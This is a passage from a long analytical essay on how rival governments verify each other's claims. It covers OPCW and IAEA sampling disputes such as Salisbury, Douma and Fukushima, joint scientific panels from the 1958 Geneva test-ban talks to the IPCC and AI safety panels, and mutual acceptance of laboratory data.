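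Drawing conclusions also exposes the IAEA to blame for what governments do with them. In June 2025 its board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack and suspended cooperation with it.

### How the OPCW tests a sample

The OPCW depends on national laboratories for much of its chemical analysis. Its own laboratory in the Netherlands prepares samples and sends them to "designated" laboratories, which keep that status by passing regular proficiency tests. The section on equivalence explains how organisers score such tests. OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018) says these laboratories must be able to analyse samples from chemical plants, weapons stores and the sites of alleged attacks.

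Inspectors keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled a sample and of the seals that protected it. At least two laboratories then analyse the material without seeing each other's results. This guards against one laboratory's mistakes, but not against contamination before the sample was divided.

The OPCW also sends control samples, whose contents it knows. A blank control contains nothing of interest, so if a laboratory finds a nerve agent in it, the laboratory's equipment is contaminated. A positive control contains a chemical that the OPCW added, which a competent laboratory should find. Laboratories shouldn't be able to tell which samples are controls, or they might take more care with those.

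### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer convicted of espionage. A police officer, Nicholas Bailey, was also taken to hospital. Britain's military laboratory at Porton Down identified a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Britain says the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s. On 12 March the British government asked Russia to explain itself within 24 hours.

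Britain then asked the OPCW to check its identification of the nerve agent. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) says that its team took blood from all three patients after checking their photo ID, and collected its own samples from places that might be contaminated. It also asked for portions of the samples that British officials had taken, to check Porton Down's analysis. Wilson (2018), the British ambassador, adds in *OPCW Executive Council meeting* that the team used only its own equipment. Two laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others the blood and other biomedical samples, and all four found the nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification and noted that the chemical was very pure.

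#### A joint investigation with the suspect

Russia had already objected to how the OPCW was doing the work. At a meeting on 4 April, Russia said it would recognise an investigation only if it followed international procedures, rested on irrefutable evidence and had "the mandatory participation of the Russian side" (Kalamanov and Rybalchenko (2018), in *Statement by G.V. Kalamanov*). It proposed a joint British and Russian investigation with technical help from the OPCW, or a team of experts from several countries. It also complained that the OPCW was sharing information only with Britain.

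Britain refused to investigate jointly with Russia. It argued that nothing in the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges a victim to investigate alongside the likely perpetrator, and that doing so "would be perverse" (United Kingdom, 2018). Russia's proposal needed a two-thirds majority in the OPCW's 41-member council (Security Council Report, 2018), but it got 6 votes, with 15 against and 17 abstentions (*Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*, 2018). China and Iran supported Russia, while India abstained (The Wire, *India opts to be neutral as UK and Russia continue to spar*).

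Both governments had a point. Russia had little information at that stage, although Britain had the full report sent to every member a week later. An agreed finding from a joint investigation could have been very persuasive. But if the investigation had needed Russia's agreement to publish anything, Russia could have blocked a finding against itself, like the biased half of the joint body in the earlier example.

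#### The control sample

On 14 April Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, challenged the measurement itself. He said experts at a Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found traces of BZ, a chemical he said had been in service in the United States and Britain. He argued that BZ fitted the patients' symptoms better and asked why the OPCW had left it out of its report (TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts' conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*).

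The OPCW's head answered four days later. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) says that 3Q, a chemical used to make BZ, was in a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Two designated laboratories had found and reported it, and the OPCW had recorded this in its report. In the samples from Salisbury, the laboratories had found only the nerve agent.

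Russia's foreign ministry called the explanation "disputable" and demanded that the OPCW release all its data, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018). The OPCW does not give members the laboratories' full reports, because that could reveal which laboratories did the work. The Spiez laboratory said that its contract prevented it from confirming or denying anything (Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018)).

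The OPCW's explanation is much more likely to be true than Lavrov's. Laboratories are supposed to find what the OPCW has put in a control sample, and the claim about BZ does not explain why all four laboratories found a nerve agent. But outsiders had to take the OPCW's word for which sample contained 3Q. The OPCW could make such a dispute easier to settle by giving its members a sealed list of the controls before any results arrive and opening it afterwards. This would resemble the warhead test in which Arden has to prepare its detectors before it learns Brume's choice.

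#### From the chemical to the culprit

Russia had a stronger case about the verdict. Shulgin (2018) pointed out in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* that the OPCW's report did not trace the chemical to Russia. Wilson agreed, telling the same meeting that neither Porton Down nor the OPCW had identified the country or laboratory that made it. Britain based its accusation on other evidence. It said that Russia had produced Novichoks, had studied putting nerve agents on door handles and had a record of assassinations, and that Russian intelligence services regarded some defectors as targets.

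Russia's chemical weapons expert replied that books and articles had described these compounds for years, so any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make them. According to a United Nations summary of a Security Council debate, several members argued that only a state-sponsored laboratory could have made a chemical as pure as the sample, while others stressed that the OPCW had blamed nobody. High purity suggests a skilled maker, but it also leaves investigators with fewer impurities that could show how the chemical was made.

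Later that year the same nerve agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury. The OPCW again confirmed which chemical it was. The sample was 97–98% pure, and the laboratories identified several impurities (OPCW, 2018).

Shulgin also said that Russia would not accept any conclusions without access to the victims, the laboratory data and all of Britain's information. He called the affair a probable British provocation. Laboratory tests could not rule that out, because a nerve agent would give the same readings whoever had put it there. But Russia's rejection of the accusation is weak evidence that it was false, since a guilty government would have rejected it too.

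### Syria: who may name the perpetrator?

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria investigated whether anyone had used chemical weapons but could not identify who. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the users. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack, according to the British statement on Salisbury. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the Security Council's response but agreed at the end of 2016 to renew the investigation.

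By Britain's count, a nerve agent killed more than 100 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The joint investigation concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia then blocked the investigation's renewal, and it ended that November.

Russia objected that the investigation's procedures, including those for handling samples, were too lax, according to a news report reprinted by IDSA (2018). This concern was reasonable because investigators had not visited the town, which opposition forces controlled, and had to depend on material that other people had collected. Russia and Iran had also proposed a fuller investigation at the OPCW within weeks of the attack, before Russia knew the result, but the council voted the proposal down (Shulgin (2017), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*).

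Britain argued that Russia would never accept an investigation that gave an answer it disliked. The timing supports this, since Russia approved the mechanism twice and closed it only after the finding on Khan Shaykhun. But the earlier finding against Islamic State is weak evidence that the investigators were impartial. Russia and Western governments were all fighting Islamic State, so investigators biased towards either side could still have blamed it.

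#### The vote that gave the OPCW the job

After another alleged attack, in the town of Douma in April 2018, the Security Council could not agree on a replacement. It rejected rival proposals for a new investigation, then a shorter Russian text that only expressed support for the OPCW's fact-finding mission (United Nations).

Britain took the question to a special conference of all the OPCW's members, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It approved extra resources for the work that November, according to U.S. State Department (2019). Russia declared its "categorical disagreement" and accused the decision's supporters of politicising the OPCW (Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). Russia had already argued in the Salisbury dispute that the OPCW's staff could draw only technical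 conclusions, not assign responsibility.

The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's members later suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. Russia had been able to stop the earlier joint investigation by itself, but to stop the new team it would need to persuade many other countries. This change made it possible to publish verdicts against Syria, but it did not make Russia or the Syrian government of the time more willing to accept them.

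#### Douma

At Douma the OPCW could collect some of its own evidence. OPCW (2018) says that its team took all the environmental samples there in the presence of Syrian officials and under its own chain of custody. The team gathered or received other samples in a neighbouring country. For the samples it received, even a good chain of custody can show only what happened after the team received them. The team's access to the site was also incomplete, as Syrian officials said they had no authority to open a locked apartment.

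Russia disputed whether an attack had happened, and brought Douma residents to The Hague for a briefing that April. Canada's representative had questioned the briefing the day before (Shulgin (2018), in *Statement by the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the OPCW*). The laboratories found no nerve agent in the samples. In 2019 the fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used, and in 2023 the investigation team blamed the Syrian air force.

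Russia's best evidence was a leaked assessment by an OPCW engineer, who judged it more likely that people had placed two gas cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. The OPCW stood by its conclusion, replying that he had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and had lacked much of its evidence. The disagreement was partly about interpretation, because the engineer and the mission were explaining the same cylinders and damaged roofs.

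### Fukushima: when the doubters take samples

Russia asked for its own experts to take part in the Salisbury investigation. China got a similar arrangement in its dispute with Japan over water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

The operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant has collected contaminated water since the 2011 accident. Treatment removes most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water molecules. Japan planned to dilute the treated water and release it into the Pacific over several decades, and asked the IAEA to review the plan. In July 2023 the agency reported that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. It added that it was neither recommending nor endorsing the release, which was Japan's decision.

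China called the report hasty. A Chinese scientist who had served in the IAEA's group of outside experts told Chinese media that the experts' contribution had been limited. The Chinese government questioned whether the data from the plant were accurate and whether the treatment equipment would keep working for decades. When Japan began releasing the water on 24 August 2023, China suspended all imports of Japanese seafood. South Korea's government said it respected the IAEA's findings but kept a narrower ban that dated from 2013.

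In September 2024 China and Japan announced an agreement that China and other countries could take their own samples under the IAEA's supervision, and that China would gradually resume imports of seafood that met its standards. Scientists from China, South Korea and Switzerland joined the IAEA in collecting seawater near the plant that October, and further rounds of sampling followed. In January 2025 Chinese authorities said that their tests of the first samples had found nothing abnormal.

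China partly reopened its market to Japanese seafood at the end of June 2025, citing the monitoring results. It still banned imports from ten of Japan's 47 prefectures, including Fukushima and Tokyo. The first shipment, of scallops, left for China in early November.

Days later, Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. On 19 November Japanese media reported that China had told Japan it was stopping seafood imports again, because the water needed more monitoring. China's foreign ministry said that Japan had not supplied technical documents it had promised, and that Takaichi's remarks had left no market for Japanese seafood in any case.

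#### Did taking part change China's mind?

China suddenly stopped imports again in November 2025, after a dispute over Taiwan, without announcing a bad test result. This suggests that politics, rather than the measurements, decided when the market closed. Politics may also have decided when it opened, because China had agreed in principle to resume imports before its scientists collected their first sample under the new arrangement.

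The sampling was still useful. Chinese officials had spent more than a year telling the public that the IAEA's review was inadequate, so they would have found it awkward to reopen the market on the basis of that review. Results from their own laboratory let them reopen it without admitting a mistake. The first section's test is what a government would have done without the result. By that test, China probably would not have reopened its market in June 2025 if its scientists had been shut out.

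What Chinese officials believed is less clear. They may have thought the water was safe all along, or the samples may have reassured some of them. But their public complaints changed. In 2023 they questioned whether the data were accurate. In November 2025, when the evidence included Chinese measurements, they asked for more monitoring and for missing documents.

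## Representation: joint scientific panels

Chinese scientists took their own samples at Fukushima, but governments more often send scientists to panels, which rarely measure anything. Panel members read existing studies, decide which ones to believe and write down what those show together. A government that dislikes an inspector's report can question the sample or the instrument, but if it dislikes a panel's report, it will question the choice of evidence, the wording or the members. It therefore has a strong interest in having some of its own scientists on the panel.

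### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argues that whether people use scientific advice depends on three qualities. Salience is how relevant the information is to a decision somebody has to make. Credibility is whether that person finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is whether they think the process was unbiased and fair, and took their concerns into account. People can judge the same report differently. For example, state officials may trust a survey by the state's best geologists while local farmers complain that the geologists don't know the land.

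Cash and colleagues studied fisheries, water management, weather forecasting and crop breeding, and concluded that advice tends to fail if its credibility, salience or legitimacy is too low. Raising one can lower another. In conventional crop breeding, scientists kept farmers out of their trials to standardise the experiments, which made the results more credible to other scientists. But the new crops were less salient to farmers because they did not suit local conditions or have the taste and storage qualities farmers wanted. Farmers also considered the process illegitimate because it had ignored them.

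Leaving people out can also make the science worse. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed, official assessments used catch data from offshore boats but had no way to include data from inshore fishermen, whose catches were falling. The inshore fishermen called this unfair, and their catches turned out to be a better warning of the collapse than the offshore data.

The theory is hard to test because Cash and colleagues say that each quality has a minimum level but don't specify it. Anyone can therefore explain an ignored report afterwards by saying that one quality was too low. The theory also largely leaves out cost. A government may find a report relevant, sound and fair, but still ignore it because acting on it would be expensive.

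### Geneva, 1958: an agreement on one explosion

In July 1958 scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. President Eisenhower wanted an agreed detection system before any political talks. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had at first objected that experts could not solve a political problem.

The American delegation deliberately combined one opponent of a test ban, one moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, the physicist James Fisk, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers with the American delegation.

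Evidence did sometimes change minds. The Soviet scientists used theory to estimate how far away a listening post could detect the sound of an explosion in the air. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the distances were much shorter. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the conference, the Soviet delegation accepted the Western figures with minor changes.

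Underground explosions were harder, because the experts had data from only one, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, they relied on the "first motion" of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so at every distant station the ground should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. The Western scientists wanted at least five stations to record the first motion clearly for each event.

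Doing that for 1-kiloton explosions would have taken about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The two sides settled on a British plan for 160 to 170, which was meant to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. It would have put 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, each with at least 30 staff. It would also have left 20 to 100 events a year unexplained. The experts agreed that inspectors should visit the sites of such events, but they did not agree on whether the Soviet Union could veto a visit.

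#### The new data

The agreement held for about four months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, five of which produced useful seismic signals. The signals were only about 60% as strong as Rainier had led scientists to expect, and the first motion was harder to read at long distances. American seismologists concluded that the experts' claims about 5-kiloton explosions applied "more nearly to about 20 KT", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

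The Soviet Union had reason to suspect a pretext, since the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a test ban. But the memorandum records a private meeting at which James Killian, the president's science adviser, presented the data. His committee favoured a ban, yet everyone at the meeting agreed that the United States had to reopen the question. When American negotiators presented the data in January 1959, Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider them.

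Scientists from the two countries finally discussed the new data in late 1959, with Fisk and Fedorov again in charge. This time they disagreed about almost everything. They fitted different formulas to the relation between an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude M:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, but for a 1-kiloton explosion the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, this difference greatly changed estimates of how many earthquakes could be mistaken for a small test. The 1958 experts had estimated 10,000 a year. The Americans now said 25,000, while the Soviet scientists said 7,400 and later 3,000.

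The formulas differed partly because the Soviet scientists left out some of the data. For a 22-kiloton test called Blanca, they wanted to exclude two Californian stations and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away because they considered the readings unreliable. They calculated an average magnitude of 5.1, compared with the Americans' 4.8. The American mathematician John Tukey said that almost any other statistician would look at such a procedure "in a very peculiar way". The Soviet scientists also excluded data from the smaller explosions. With data from only five explosions, these choices could change the formula considerably.

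The scientists also disagreed about how well decoupling could hide a test. Two American physicists, Albert Latter and Hans Bethe, argued that it could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300. Latter opposed a test ban, and Fedorov attacked him for it. Fedorov had much less reason to discount Bethe, who was an outspoken supporter of arms control and whose own cause was seriously set back by the theory. The Soviet delegation still rejected the theory as speculation.

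Every scientist ended up on his own country's side. Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough that each side could honestly reach the conclusion it preferred.

The United States then proposed a treaty with a size threshold, which the State Department had recommended in a message partly to "bypass" the scientists' disagreement. This proposal also failed, and the treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the 1958 network. The Americans were right that the 1958 report rested on too little evidence, but they underestimated how quickly the science would improve.

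### Acid rain between friends

Canada and the United States were allies, but their joint panels on acid rain did little better. Sulphur dioxide from power plants and smelters turns into acid in the air, which can fall hundreds of kilometres away and damage lakes. About half of the acid falling on eastern Canada came from the United States, and much less blew from Canada into the United States.

In August 1980 the United States and Canada agreed to set up joint scientific work groups to prepare for negotiations. The agreement, reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, lists groups on subjects such as acid rain damage and the movement of pollution through the air. Ronald Reagan, who was sceptical of new pollution controls, became president five months later.

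In February 1982 Canada proposed that it and the United States halve their sulphur dioxide emissions by 1990, to keep sulphate in rainfall below 20 kilograms per hectare a year. The United States rejected this in June as premature, according to *Acid rain clouds US and Canadian relations*. The American and Canadian members of the work groups had the same measurements of lakes and rain, but they wrote separate conclusions in their final report on damage. The Canadians thought the evidence supported a limit of 20 kilograms, while the Americans thought it was too weak to support any numerical limit.

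The United States and Canada also could not agree on who should review the work. They had planned a joint review by their national academies, but the White House appointed its own panel, led by the oceanographer William Nierenberg, and Canada used its Royal Society. Nierenberg's panel nonetheless advised in 1983 that the United States should start cutting emissions without waiting for certainty. This advice should have been especially persuasive because it went against the interest of the administration that had chosen the panel, but the administration still preferred more research. According to the National Academies, the annual budget of the main American research programme rose from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987.

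Congress passed a law in 1990, under President George H. W. Bush, to cut the emissions, and the two countries signed an air quality agreement the following year. *Brian Mulroney's Personal Diplomacy* credits the Canadian prime minister's lobbying, a Canadian campaign group and the change of American leadership. The extra research may have helped, but an election largely settled the question that had divided the work groups.

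### Acid rain between enemies

Europe did better, although its pollution crossed the border between two hostile alliances. The European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP) began in 1977, and in 1979 Eastern and Western governments signed a convention that made it their common source of data. Unlike most panels, EMEP organised measurements. Countries sampled air and rain at their own stations using shared methods, and reported their emissions. Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow then calculated how much of each country's pollution fell on every other country.

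The calculation for sulphur is essentially

D_j = Σ_i t_ij E_i + b_j.

Here D_j is the sulphur that falls on country j, E_i is the sulphur that country i emits, t_ij is the share of i's emissions that lands on j, and b_j is background sulphur from elsewhere. The early model divided Europe into squares 150 kilometres across, so governments could take part without revealing much about individual factories.

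A second model, RAINS, included the cost of cutting emissions. Scientists built it in the 1980s at an institute near Vienna that American, Soviet and other scientific academies had founded together. RAINS compared the sulphur falling on an area with the area's "critical load", the most that its soil and water could absorb without damage, and searched for the cheapest set of emission cuts that would meet a chosen target.

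In the example of Arden and Brume, each emits 1,000 kilotonnes of sulphur a year. Half of Brume's emissions and 30% of Arden's fall on Brume, which therefore receives 800 kilotonnes but can tolerate only 650. Brume could reach that level by cutting its own emissions by 300 kilotonnes at $1,000 a tonne, for a total of $300 million. Arden could achieve the same result by cutting 500 kilotonnes at $400 a tonne, for $200 million. The model would select Arden's cut because it costs less, but Arden can accept every number in the calculation and still refuse to pay, since most of Brume's pollution is its own.

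The first sulphur agreement, in 1985, was made without RAINS and required each country to cut either its emissions or the amount crossing its borders by 30%. The second option suited the Soviet Union, which could concentrate its cuts near its western border. Britain and Poland, both large polluters, stayed out. The second agreement, in 1994, used RAINS and set different targets for different countries. It aimed to close 60% of the gap between the sulphur an area received in 1990 and its critical load. An area that received 30 units and could tolerate 10 would go down to 18. Several governments promised smaller or later cuts than those calculated with RAINS, but they argued about their own targets and mostly did not challenge the model.

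By 1994 the Cold War was over, so only the 1985 agreement is evidence about hostile governments. Complying with it cost many of them little. The Soviet Union also had diplomatic reasons to take part, since it had promoted environmental cooperation as part of better relations with the West.

#### What differed

| Panel | Members | Control of the text | Cost of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1958 | Government delegations | Both sides had to agree | Low at first, since there was no treaty yet |
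| Geneva, 1959 | Government delegations with the same leaders | Each side stated its own view | High, since it affected inspections and the ban itself |
| US–Canada work groups | Scientists chosen by the two governments | Joint report, separate conclusions on damage | High for American power plants |
| EMEP and RAINS | Scientists at shared centres, using national data | Scientists ran the models, governments set the targets | Low for many countries in 1985, higher in 1994 |

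All four panels gave each side its own scientists, so representation cannot explain why two succeeded and two failed. How much a side stood to lose by accepting the conclusion fits the outcomes better. At Geneva in 1958, the experts also agreed more easily because they had only one underground explosion to argue about.

Another advantage of the European arrangement was that scientists only had to tell each government where the pollution went and what different cuts would cost. Negotiators decided how much pollution was acceptable. The American and Canadian groups, by contrast, were arguing over a limit that one government had already proposed and the other had already rejected.

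### When governments approve every line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, has a more formal way of handling disagreement. Scientists write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates must then reach consensus on each line of the summary. The scientists attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the long report. Governments accept the long report as a whole, without editing every sentence.

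The main argument for this procedure is that a government cannot easily dismiss a sentence its own delegate approved. The procedure also gives countries with few climate scientists a say. Cash and colleagues note that participants from developing countries began to question the IPCC early on because it included too few of their scientists and perspectives. Delegates have to explain the text to ministers, so their questions can make it clearer.

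The main argument against it is that a few reluctant governments can weaken the summary. In 2014 delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the groupings might have affected later negotiations over who had to make cuts. Robert Stavins, an American economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had also removed most of the summary's findings on his subject. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

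Approval does not guarantee acceptance either. In October 2018 the United States joined other governments in approving the summary of a report on 1.5°C of global warming, but said this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, at a UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait opposed a text that would have "welcomed" the same report. Welcoming the report might have put more pressure on them to cut emissions than approving its summary had.

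### Two panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Each edition reviews research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. About 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the scientists who write the report decide what it says. The report describes disagreements among experts and does not recommend policies.

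China was among the governments that backed the 2026 edition. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second, Bengio confirmed. If the report had needed line-by-line approval, the United States could have blocked it or bargained over its wording. Bengio's team could publish without American consent, but the US government has not committed itself to any of the findings.

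The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The Secretary-General then recommended a list, which includes two Americans and two Chinese. The panel's task is to write an annual report based on existing research.

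The UN General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) quotes the American representative, who called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

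This was an objection to the panel's legitimacy, made before the panel had published any findings. Including American scientists did not resolve it, because they represent only themselves. The reference to competition suggests that Washington was also considering the harm the panel's conclusions might do. The panel can only summarise research and cannot regulate anybody, but other governments could use its reports to justify rules for American companies.

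China's representative asked the panel to treat "capacity-building" (helping countries develop their own AI expertise) as a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of mostly developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote. Supporting the panel has required little of China so far. That support would be better tested if the panel found a leading Chinese model unsafe.

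Ukraine abstained because of one member, an expert nominated by Russia. It said he helped to manage a leading state-owned bank and had links to other Russian institutions. A single member could block a finding if the panel requires everyone to agree, but would have only one of 40 votes if it decides by majority. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

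Both AI panels also lack the kind of shared measurements that EMEP had. European negotiators could argue about targets because stations across the continent had sampled the air in similar ways. The AI panels have to rely largely on tests that companies, institutes and universities ran with different tasks, prompts and computing budgets, and adding Chinese or American members will not make those results comparable.

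## Equivalence: when authorities accept each other's laboratories

Chemical regulators use shared methods, as EMEP did for air pollution, and are also legally required to accept each other's results. If a laboratory in Brazil tests a pesticide on rats according to agreed rules, Japan's regulators have to accept the study, even though nobody from Japan watched the experiment. Under this arrangement, called mutual recognition, authorities agree to accept results from each other's approved laboratories.

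### Testing a chemical once

The duty comes from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires members to accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratories follow two sets of rules. The Test Guidelines contain more than 160 methods for measuring properties such as whether a chemical irritates skin. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice describe how to run and document a study. They require one named director to answer for the whole study, colleagues independent of it to check that it follows the rules, and the laboratory to keep the original records.

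These rules were partly a response to fraud. In the 1970s American officials found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large toxicology laboratory, had fabricated results from animal experiments. The OECD points out that full records make fabrication harder, because inspectors can audit a study long after it has ended.

The Government of Canada explains that a second OECD act, in 1989, limited the duty to accept data to countries that set up an inspectorate to visit laboratories and audit studies. The OECD evaluates these inspectorates. A country outside the OECD becomes a full participant only after experts from three member governments have visited and approved its inspectorate, according to JD Supra's *China in Talks to Join the OECD System*. Japanese officials may therefore have helped examine Brazil's inspectorate, though they have never seen the laboratory that tested the pesticide.

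Passing this evaluation matters more than belonging to the OECD. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists Chile, Colombia and Iceland as members that have not passed. They must accept other countries' data, but nobody has to accept theirs. Argentina is not a member but has passed, so others must accept its data on pesticides and industrial chemicals, though not on medicines.

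The OECD's *Mutual Acceptance of Data system* lists seven participants from outside the organisation: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China is not among them, despite the talks that JD Supra reported before Thailand joined in 2020, so the system is weak evidence of what hostile governments would accept. But it can survive a political break between friendly governments. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, explained in *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019) that leaving the European Union would not affect the acceptance of British data, because the duty to accept it came from the OECD.

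#### The same study, two decisions

A government that accepts a study still decides for itself how to interpret it and which tests to require before a company may sell a chemical.

Suppose a study finds that rats can eat 10 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight every day without harm. Arden divides this by 100, in case people are more sensitive than rats and some people are more sensitive than others, and sets a daily limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. Brume is more cautious about children, so it divides by 1,000 and sets a limit of 0.01. If people are likely to take in 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day, Arden will approve the pesticide and Brume will ban it, although both accept the same study. Governments probably agreed to a binding rule against demanding repeat tests partly because they could still ban the product.

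The system also saves companies a lot of money. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net saving from its chemicals programme at about €309.5 million a year, nearly all from avoiding repeated tests. About two-thirds of the gross saving comes from only 11 new pesticides a year. Testing one costs about €21.5 million, and companies sell it in an average of 3.5 regions of the world, so without mutual recognition they might have to repeat tests in 2.5 of them. The OECD assumes that regulators there would refuse 35% of the foreign data:

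11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million.

The 35% comes from surveys of industry, and nobody can observe how regulators would behave without the system. If they refused only 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million. The OECD considers its assumption conservative, because countries would be unlikely to accept so much data produced by methods different from their own.

The company that wants to sell the chemical usually pays for the study. The OECD system allows this conflict of interest but requires records, inspections and fixed methods to limit it. A laboratory can still follow every rule and use a test that would miss harm caused by the chemical. In a long dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics, university scientists complained that regulators gave too much weight to a few industry-funded studies because those studies had followed good laboratory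 practice, and too little to the many university studies that reported harm.

### Checking the answers

Good records show how a laboratory worked, while a proficiency test, which uses a sample of known value, shows whether it gets the right answer. Organisers often score the result with

E_n = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²).

Here x_lab is the laboratory's result and x_ref is the organiser's reference value. U_lab and U_ref are the margins of error that the laboratory and the organiser claim for these values, normally wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time. The laboratory passes if the score is between −1 and 1.

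Suppose a laboratory reports 10.4 ± 0.3 for a sample with a reference value of 10.0 ± 0.2. The score is 0.4 / √(0.09 + 0.04), or 1.11, so the laboratory fails. The two ranges overlap slightly, between 10.1 and 10.2, but the true value is unlikely to be there, because the laboratory's error and the organiser's would both have to be large and in opposite directions.

The same laboratory would have passed if it had reported 10.4 ± 0.5, because the score would have been 0.74. Passing therefore shows that a laboratory's margin of error is realistic, but not that its measurements are precise enough for a particular decision. If the legal limit is 10.3, a regulator can't tell from a result of 10.4 ± 0.5 whether the true value is above or below it.

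One failure doesn't prove much either. A competent laboratory with correctly stated margins will fail about one test in 20 by chance, so it has nearly a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tests. Organisers look for repeated failures, or for results that are always too high. (The OPCW's tests for its laboratories mainly check whether they identify the right chemicals, so they need a different kind of score.)

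The formula would be hard to use for AI because it requires a reference value. For a chemical sample, an organiser can get that value from a better instrument, but no such instrument exists for measuring how well an AI model can hack. Laboratories could test the same model and compare their results, but if they all used weak prompts, they would agree with one another and all underestimate the model's ability.

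### Security certificates with a ceiling

Governments have been more cautious about recognising each other's tests of security products, such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for such tests, an approved laboratory examines the product and a national authority issues a certificate. About 30 countries recognise these certificates under a shared arrangement that does not include China or Russia.

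The standard has seven levels of scrutiny, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the current arrangement, ratified in 2014, covers only certificates up to EAL 2 and those based on requirements the members have agreed for one type of product. At EAL 2, testers study design documents, repeat some of the developer's tests and try fairly simple attacks. They do not have to read the source code until EAL 4.

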